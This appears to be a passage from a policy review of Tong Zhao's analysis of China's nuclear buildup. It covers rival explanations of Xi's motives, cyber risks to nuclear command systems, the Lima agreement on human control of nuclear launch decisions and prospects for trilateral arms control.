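Zhao's own explanation starts with Xi's belief, when he took power in 2012, that the United States would resist China more strongly as the gap in power between them narrowed. In this account, Xi wanted a stronger military in advance to discourage that resistance, and had no single American weapon in mind. The table combines the instructions Zhao lists with Kristensen and Korda's construction dates.

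| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | Xi tells the missile force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders rarely used for it |
| December 2015 | Xi makes it a full military service, the Rocket Force |
| 2016 | Xi visits its headquarters and tells it to speed up |
| 2018 | Xi tells the navy that sea-based nuclear forces must "massively develop" |
| March 2020 | Construction starts at Yumen |
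| Autumn 2020 | The party's plan calls for a "high-level strategic deterrent" |
| February 2021 | Construction starts at Hami |
| March 2021 | Xi tells the military to "accelerate" that work |
| April or May 2021 | Construction starts at Ordos |
| October 2022 | Xi announces the goal of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" |

In Zhao's account, Xi's policies then helped produce the hostility Xi had expected. Repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong and military bases in the South China Sea alarmed Western governments, whose criticism convinced Beijing that they wanted to contain China or even overthrow its political system. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly told leaders that the international environment was the worst since 1989 and that China should prepare for a possible armed confrontation with the United States. Zhao thinks this sense of danger led Xi to speed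 up the buildup.

The dates support the early decision better than the later acceleration. China was already building at Yumen before the party's 2020 plan, and at Hami before Xi's March 2021 instruction. Only construction at Ordos began afterwards, and planners must have started work on it earlier. Xi could have ordered the acceleration privately in 2018 or 2019, when relations were already worsening, but his public statements cannot establish this.

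Zhao next points to a Chinese belief that a larger arsenal will make Washington accept China. The Chinese military calls this use of the arsenal *strategic counterbalance*, which Zhao takes to mean using strategic forces to influence a rival's overall behaviour, including in peacetime. The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* says that deterrence can, under certain conditions, "directly achieve political goals". A source close to Xi told the Wall Street Journal that an inferior nuclear force would only bring more American pressure. Xi praised Russia for putting its nuclear forces first while its economy was weak.

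Zhao finds a precedent in 1964, when Mao Zedong chose to test China's first nuclear device as soon as it was ready rather than wait until China was closer to having a usable weapon. Waiting was safer, because a test would reveal the programme while enemies could still destroy it. Mao went ahead because he thought the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to "scare people". Zhao sees the same hurry in the choice of silos, which China can build faster than submarines or bombers. He adds that haste, as well as corruption, may explain recent reports of missiles filled with water and silo lids that would not open.

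Zhao does not think the belief is sound. In *The Real Motives for China's Nuclear Expansion*, a *Foreign Affairs* article from the same year, he calls it "untested". Nobody in Beijing has explained how more warheads would persuade Washington to lift export controls or stop criticizing China's political system. Soviet nuclear weapons didn't prevent sanctions or proxy wars. China could create a link between its arsenal and U.S. policy by raising military tension around Taiwan until Washington softened its political position, or by refusing arms control talks until it did. But Zhao expects the buildup to make Washington more hostile, which Chinese leaders would take as proof that they need more weapons. A political aim also gives planners no obvious point to stop building.

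Zhao doesn't conclude that China wants as many nuclear weapons as the United States. Chinese military leaders still talk about "asymmetrical" forces and "selective development", and he thinks Xi is probably deciding the arsenal's size step by step. If so, diplomacy could still influence how large it becomes.

### Who could have objected

Nuclear scientists had direct access to China's earlier leaders and often argued for restraint. Zhao writes that Xi's demand for "absolute loyalty" made such advice dangerous. Around 2016, experts held a modest debate about whether China should expand its nuclear forces, but Xi's personal interest in a stronger arsenal made the debate irrelevant. Zhao compares this with the Zero COVID policy, which public health experts could not challenge because Xi had endorsed it.

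Leveringhaus, in *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, also finds that the expert community has shrunk and lost influence since 2012. This is useful support for Zhao because Leveringhaus first drafted the article before Zhao's report came out, though the final version relies on Zhao for several points. Leveringhaus also gives more ordinary causes for the decline, such as retirement and pandemic travel restrictions.

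Under Xi, the military gained freedom while the experts lost it. Mao and Deng Xiaoping, who led China in the 1980s, had told the armed forces to keep the arsenal modest. Xi removed that restraint but gave only general directions, so officers had to work out the details and had good reason to do more than he expected rather than less. Zhao argues that Xi's support protects their choices from outside review. Xi can evidently still punish officers he considers corrupt or disloyal, even if nobody independent reviews how many missiles they need. In 2023, as Leveringhaus notes, the party removed the Rocket Force's commander and his deputies in an anti-corruption campaign.

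One result is growing Chinese interest in what Zhao calls *escalation management*, the ability to answer a limited nuclear attack with a limited response and end the war on acceptable terms. Chinese planners fear that the United States might use a few low-yield weapons if it were losing a conventional war over Taiwan. Accurate regional missiles would help China respond in kind. But Zhao doesn't think escalation management explains the whole buildup, because more than 300 silos for intercontinental missiles have no direct role in a regional nuclear exchange.

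### Advice to the two governments

Zhao asks Washington to separate likely threats from remote ones, make its nuclear policy less ambiguous and consider whether its countermeasures will make China feel even less secure. He asks Beijing to specify its concerns, decide what reassurance it wants and strengthen its internal review of nuclear policy. He also wants China to reassure its neighbours that it will not use conventional force against them, since their fears make it harder for the United States to accept mutual vulnerability. He recommends that both governments seek agreement on principles of behaviour and let their experts study disputed questions together.

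Zhao's advice to Beijing is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. He calls for frank internal review, but by his own account the system punishes people for questioning Xi. Only Xi could change that, and to do so he would first have to doubt the policy himself.

### Rival explanations

Zhang argues that China has kept its old strategy but changed its main adversary. In the 1980s China built its force to hit Soviet cities and stopped once it could. It had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main threat, and during the military reforms of 2015–16 they decided how large a new force should be. Zhang thinks their main worry was whether their missiles could survive American attacks and get past American defences.

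Zhang agrees with Zhao more than the labels "technical" and "political" suggest. Both think the Chinese leaders' view of the United States changed first, and both see 2015–16 as important. They disagree about what the missiles are for. Zhang thinks China needs them to retaliate, while Zhao thinks it also wants them to change how Washington treats China in peacetime.

Zhao has a good reply to part of this. He argues that Chinese planners had already prepared for the worst case, an all-out American first strike, so a more hostile Washington should not have changed their calculations. He adds that when Xi gave his early orders, the United States had no new plans that would have made such a strike much more effective. But he admits that Beijing could reasonably worry more about an old weakness once it thought the United States was more likely to exploit it, and that is nearly all Zhang's explanation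 requires.

Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, also study Chinese-language debates. They find that conventional and nuclear forces are entangled in an emerging security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look threatening to the other. Zhao's section on Taiwan contains an example. As China's conventional forces grow stronger, Chinese experts expect the United States to rely more on nuclear threats, so they want more nuclear options for China. Washington may then suspect that China is planning to use nuclear weapons first. The security dilemma explains the regional missiles better than Xi's wish for respect does, but it gives less weight to the domestic changes that Zhao documents.

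Other analysts see the buildup as preparation for coercion or war. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, thinks China is probably moving towards a force for regional nuclear war, with options for limited first use. On Zhao's point about the silos, Ellis suggests that long-range missiles could deter the United States from defending Taiwan by threatening American cities, even if China never fired them in a regional war. Zhao's evidence gives this view some support, because it includes Chinese military writings, made public in the mid-2000s, that discuss threatening nuclear use in response to major conventional attacks. Zhao still thinks China is unlikely to break its no-first-use pledge openly, but he expects bolder nuclear threats in a crisis.

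The more extreme claim that China is racing towards equality with the United States fits the numbers poorly. Schneider quotes a prediction that China may reach it within four or five years. Starting from Kristensen and colleagues' estimate of 620 warheads, China would have to add about 186 a year for five years just to reach 1,550. That is nearly twice the fastest recent rate the Pentagon has reported. Matching a total stockpile of 3,800 in the same period would require more than 600 a year.

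### What evidence could decide between them

The plans from 2015–16 would be the best evidence. If they contain a target number based on how many missiles would survive an American attack, Zhang is largely right. If officers chose a large number to please Xi or impress Washington, or had no target at all, that would support Zhao.

Since those plans are secret, China's future behaviour may be a more useful test of the two explanations. Zhang expects the size of the buildup to depend heavily on American missile defences and on weapons that can destroy Chinese missiles. If Washington limited both while political relations stayed bad, and China kept building just as fast, that would cast doubt on Zhang's explanation. If relations improved and China slowed down despite stronger American defences, that would support Zhao's. The slower warhead production that the Pentagon reported for 2024 doesn't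 settle the question, because the turmoil in the Rocket Force could have caused it.

Exercises that begin with a Chinese nuclear strike, or new low-yield warheads on regional missiles, would strengthen the case that China plans to use nuclear weapons first, although low-yield weapons could also be used for limited retaliation. Faster launch procedures alone would be weak evidence, since launch on warning can be compatible with no first use.

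Zhao's private conversations with Chinese experts are little help in establishing what Xi wanted from the buildup, because those experts took no part in the decision. In 2021 several security experts asked Zhao whether the silos were really windmills, and in 2024 he reported that many nuclear experts still did not understand the military reason for the buildup. Experts willing to talk to a researcher at an American institute may also be more sceptical of the buildup than those who planned it.

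## 2021–2026: AI, command systems and proposals for reducing nuclear risk

By 2024 Zhao had traced China's buildup mainly to domestic politics. Foreign governments can do little to change those politics, but they can still try to prevent misunderstandings that might turn a crisis into a nuclear war. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) examines one source of such misunderstandings, the hacking of nuclear command systems (NC3).

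Their paper came out of four years of meetings between the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese research institute. The arguments and proposals are those of its seven authors, who list Zhao among 14 Chinese experts they consulted.

### How spying can look like an attack

Espionage and sabotage both begin with breaking into a network. An intruder who broke in to copy messages can often change or block them too, so a defender who finds the intruder's software learns that someone has access, but not what they intend to do with it.

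Suppose American and Chinese forces are facing each other near Taiwan, and Chinese technicians find American software on a server that carries data from early-warning radars. Washington may have put it there to learn whether China was preparing to launch, and the data might even reassure American officials. But Beijing has to consider that the same software could blind the radars just before an attack. Even if Chinese experts think spying is 95 percent likely, China could lose its ability to retaliate if they are wrong. Beijing might respond by attaching warheads to missiles or giving local commanders authority to launch. If American intelligence noticed, Washington could conclude that China was about to strike first.

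Intruders can also enter a nuclear system by mistake. China may use one command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon is linking all the services' sensors and communications in a network that officials expect to be "intertwined" with NC3. An American team trying to disrupt China's conventional missiles could therefore disable nuclear ones without knowing it. Secrecy makes this more likely, because cyber operators often don't know which systems the nuclear forces depend on. Zhao described a similar danger in 2018, involving radio stations that might serve both attack and missile submarines.

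Chinese experts consulted for the project said that China was the weaker side in cyberspace, and they assumed Washington knew China's arsenal was too small to disarm the United States. Levite and colleagues conclude that China may underestimate how much its own spying alarms Americans. The assumption about the arsenal has become less safe since 2021 because the arsenal has grown so much.

AI is a small part of the paper. The authors expected it to make false alarms more likely and command systems harder for their own operators to understand. They also feared that a government that lost confidence in its command system might compensate by handing more of the analysis to AI.

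### What restraint would require

The most ambitious proposal is for both governments to promise not to break into each other's core NC3 systems. The authors suggest three ways to do this. The difficulties in the last column are mostly inferred from how each would work.

| Method | What the governments would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared description | Agree in general terms which systems are off limits, such as command posts and warning satellites | Many systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces |
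| Lists | Tell each other which particular systems to leave alone | A list shows the other side what matters most, and leaves everything else open to intrusion |
| Notice and withdrawal | Complain when they find an intruder, who must then leave or explain | A complaint reveals what the defender can detect |

Notice and withdrawal looks the most workable, since neither government would have to describe its network in advance. It would also give an innocent government a chance to deny responsibility and help find the real intruder. But the defender would have to believe the suspected country's answer during a crisis.

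The Chinese participants generally welcomed such promises, but the Americans did not. The Americans assumed that China would start any war, and wanted to keep the ability to disrupt its missiles. They also doubted that China would keep its word. The Chinese participants doubted that China could attack American systems as effectively, so China would have given up less by making the promise. The Americans did want each government to control hackers working from its own territory, but the Chinese thought this unrealistic in the current political climate.

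Levite and colleagues also recommend that each government review the political, technical, operational, intelligence and legal risks of its cyber operations more carefully. They want the two countries to declare that only the leaders who can authorize nuclear use may authorize an attack on NC3. A government could adopt such rules alone and in secret, which makes them the most practical part of the paper. They would prevent some reckless operations, but an adversary that couldn't see the rules would still have reason to fear an attack.

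### What Zhao has said about AI

Zhao has written little about AI. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and scholars, lists about 50 of his articles, talks and press appearances from 2021 to 2024. Only one title mentions AI, that of a newspaper article that quotes him. Most of his comments on AI are quotations in the press, and they concern Chinese diplomacy more than the technology.

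In November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi met in California, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. Zhao doubted this, writing in an email that the two sides "may not be there yet", which Breaking Defense quoted in *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). The summit produced no such pledge. Biden announced only that experts from the two countries would discuss AI risk and safety.

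The same article quotes Zhao on why China had not joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 45 other countries had endorsed. He said Beijing was still trying to counter American efforts to set the standards for AI, especially in military matters. It also objected to the word "responsible", which it considered politically charged and too vague.

The objection has some merit, since a government can call almost any weapon responsible. But China has also used definitions to its advantage. Breaking Defense reports that Beijing counts a weapon as autonomous only if humans can neither supervise it nor switch it off, so China can support a ban that covers hardly any weapons a military would want.

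Zhao also thought China was reluctant to give the UN General Assembly a larger role in regulating military AI. China preferred talks in Geneva, where every country has a veto. China abstained when the General Assembly's members voted 164 to five for a study of autonomous weapons.

In September 2024 China declined to sign an international declaration on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. Zhao told the South China Morning Post that Beijing was joining discussions while remaining "extremely cautious about making specific commitments" that could restrict it later, according to APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. In 2023 he had suggested that China may object to rules because the United States wrote them. This comment adds a second possible motive, that China wants to keep its own options open.

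Zhao's most useful comments are a few paragraphs he wrote himself in *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* (2024). He advised other governments to seek Beijing's support for broad principles before proposing specific limits, arguing that once China's leaders publicly endorse a principle, officials and experts have room to work out the details. His example was human involvement in nuclear decisions. He suggested that later talks could cover what counts as adequate human oversight, which fail-safes would stop a faulty system from causing a launch, and how simulations could show leaders where AI advice goes wrong.

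On 14 July 2026, Zhao joined a panel on the use of AI in nuclear weapon systems, alongside Jason Pruet of OpenAI, the physicist Andre Geim and others. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, names Zhao as a panellist but doesn't report his remarks. The panel was apparently part of the assembly described in *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026), where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders warned that combining AI and nuclear weapons was eroding human control. Zhao's participation doesn't show that he agreed with their entire appeal.

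### The Lima statement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva about six months after the California summit. In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant result of a process whose achievements were otherwise modest.

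The agreement fits Zhao's advice from ten months earlier, because it was a broad principle with no specific limits. It also helps separate the two motives he had described, because Xi accepted in a joint statement with the American president roughly what China had refused to sign in a larger group two months before. This suggests that who wrote the rule mattered as well as what it required, although the September declaration may have contained other things that Beijing disliked.

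The United States had also found it hard to win support for the principle. The first version of its 2023 declaration included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but American officials removed it after consulting other governments because they feared it would stop some from signing.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the Lima agreement as covering the authorization and execution of a launch. An AI system can influence a decision long before then. It might classify a radar signal as an incoming missile, estimate how many Chinese or American weapons would survive, and give the president three possible responses. If the president picks one within five minutes, a human has made the decision, but most of what the president knew came from the software. Kimball therefore calls human control necessary but insufficient. He warns that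 people under stress tend to trust a machine's judgement over their own, though AI systems often present wrong answers confidently.

The problem is particularly serious for a country moving towards launch on warning, as the Pentagon believes China is. Faster analysis would give the leader more time to think, but the military might respond by demanding a faster decision or relying on AI warnings that nobody has time to check.

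Verifying limits on AI in NC3 would be very hard because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software in a command post. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret networks in both countries, and operators could install different software after the inspectors left. Levite and colleagues found that even a promise not to hack those networks would be extremely difficult to verify.

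An unverifiable promise may still be useful, because both leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a war. Self-interest is a weaker safeguard against automatic retaliation. A government that fears an attack on its leaders might want a system that can respond after their deaths, and the Soviet Union developed one, known as Dead Hand. Self-interest also would not settle how much warning and analysis to leave to AI, which the Lima agreement does not address.

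Kimball proposes regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to escalation. The reports and firebreaks seem more realistic than the audits, because a government could adopt them without letting foreigners into its command posts. Few such measures seem to have followed from Lima. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice. Zhao had expected a public principle to make such talks possible, but so far it has not been enough to produce them.

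*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements on either subject, because worry about AI has created some momentum for cooperation. The institute is now looking for measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.

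### *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*

Zhao published *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* on 23 September 2026. He argues that widening gaps in perception are driving the nuclear competition more than deliberate strategy is. Both countries want to avoid nuclear war, but they disagree about what nuclear weapons are for, who is likely to use them first, what makes a deterrent credible and what would reassure the other side.

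He first asks whose strategy is more aggressive. Chinese analysts usually judge this by whether a country uses nuclear weapons to deal with non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They consider the United States aggressive on both counts, because American policy gives nuclear weapons a role against some non-nuclear threats and the US military seeks *damage limitation*, or reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do.

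American officials reply that the United States would use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances, and that limiting damage to their own country is rational. They worry mainly about Chinese first use. American strategists tend to expect that China would threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war, and Beijing's failure to explain its buildup makes this seem more likely to them.

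Damage limitation shows how both sides can be sincere and still frighten each other. Destroying Chinese missiles on the ground could save American cities, but the ability to do so gives Beijing a reason to build more missiles.

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) gives independent evidence of such gaps. In a private crisis simulation that Swaine helped organize, the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw its actions as preparations for combat. One simulation can't show how often real governments would make this mistake, but the participants made it without the fear and time pressure of a real crisis.

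Zhao's emphasis on perception is a little hard to reconcile with his 2024 report. If Xi wants a larger arsenal because he thinks it will make Washington accept China, the buildup has a purpose, even if a vague one. Zhao could answer that this belief is itself a misperception, but even a perfect explanation of US nuclear policy would not necessarily change what Xi hopes to gain from the weapons. Some of the conflict is also real rather than a result of misperception. Zhao explained in his January 2024 article that Washington considers its own option of first use justified and China's unjustified, partly because it regards an invasion of Taiwan as unjust. Beijing could fully understand that reasoning and still reject it.

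The 2026 paper covers six issue areas, with topics including the aims of deterrence, the credibility of no first use, managing escalation, putting agreed principles into practice, strategic stability, missile defence, outer space and the risk that more countries in the region will seek nuclear weapons. The introduction does not list AI among the paper's subjects. Zhao recommends measures on transparency, signalling, restraint and managing disagreement, and he wants both governments to examine the drawbacks of their own policies instead of assuming the worst about the other's.

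Zhao had already suggested practical steps on several of these subjects in January 2024. He proposed that the two governments discuss what would make a no-first-use pledge believable, without naming a country. One sign would be not keeping vulnerable, fast-flying nuclear missiles near a likely battlefield, where they would be most useful if fired first. Another would be a domestic procedure for checking that a leader's launch order complies with the pledge. Leaving out names would make the discussion easier to start, but it would also let both governments agree on the criteria and then deny that they had failed to meet them.

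He suggested discussing mutual vulnerability in the same way, without naming countries. China is a weaker nuclear power than the United States but a stronger one than India, so such a discussion might lead Chinese officials to consider what they would be willing to promise a weaker rival. He also wanted Washington to define more precisely the intended limits of its missile defences and of its ability to destroy Chinese missiles on the ground.

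His most practical proposal is to correct factual mistakes. Since at least 2020, Chinese experts have believed that the United States was putting conventional warheads on some of its intercontinental missiles. Zhao says this is wrong, but the belief may have encouraged China to consider building such missiles itself. If China built them, Washington might expand its missile defences to stop them, and Beijing would then worry more about whether its nuclear missiles could get through. He found similar mistakes about American hypersonic missiles, which carry only conventional warheads, and about supposed American weapons for attacking the ground from space.

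Public documents could settle many of these questions with little political risk. Getting the corrections to decision-makers is harder. Zhao wants foreign institutes to meet Chinese experts more often and expose them to American debates, which he thinks would strengthen the experts' position at home. Yet his own account suggests that they lack access to Xi more than they lack information. He therefore also wants Chinese defence officials, and ideally military officers, to join the diplomats in official talks.

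### Arms control and the Shenzhen summit

Zhao sees "little foreseeable prospect" of immediate arms control agreements, and his earlier work largely explains why. Beijing expects a larger arsenal to help stabilize relations, so it regards limits on it as a trap. It also wants the United States to accept no first use or mutual vulnerability before broader nuclear talks. Washington is reluctant because it fears that China would then feel freer to use conventional force against Taiwan or American allies.

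Chinese officials also say that the political relationship must improve first. Acton, Zhao and Li (2018) had already urged China, Russia and the United States, in *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement*, to start managing new technologies without waiting for better political relations.

The difference in arsenal size is another obstacle. Under the New START limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which bound the United States and Russia until February 2026, China could more than double its stockpile. If all three countries froze their arsenals instead, China would have to accept a much smaller force than the other two.

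Several analysts were more hopeful before a meeting planned for 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen between Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, saw the leaders' first three-way meeting as a chance to start work on a trilateral arms control agreement. The Trump administration wanted to discuss "denuclearization", and Williams (2026), in *Trilateral “Denuclearization”*, advised it to use the talks to prepare for trilateral arms control and press for transparency. The day before the planned meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) argued that even a clear instruction from the leaders to begin expert talks would be a significant result.

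That last goal is closest to Zhao's approach, since a leader's instruction could permit Chinese officials to discuss details. Zhang's proposal is compatible with Zhao's approach as a long-term aim, but would require Beijing to accept negotiations over numbers much sooner than Zhao expects.

The meeting seems to have achieved little. Rym Momtaz wrote in a Carnegie Endowment commentary on European security that a trilateral summit in China, evidently this one, "yielded little more than a photo opportunity" for Putin. Her judgement is compatible with a quiet instruction to begin expert talks, but not with a breakthrough on trilateral arms control.
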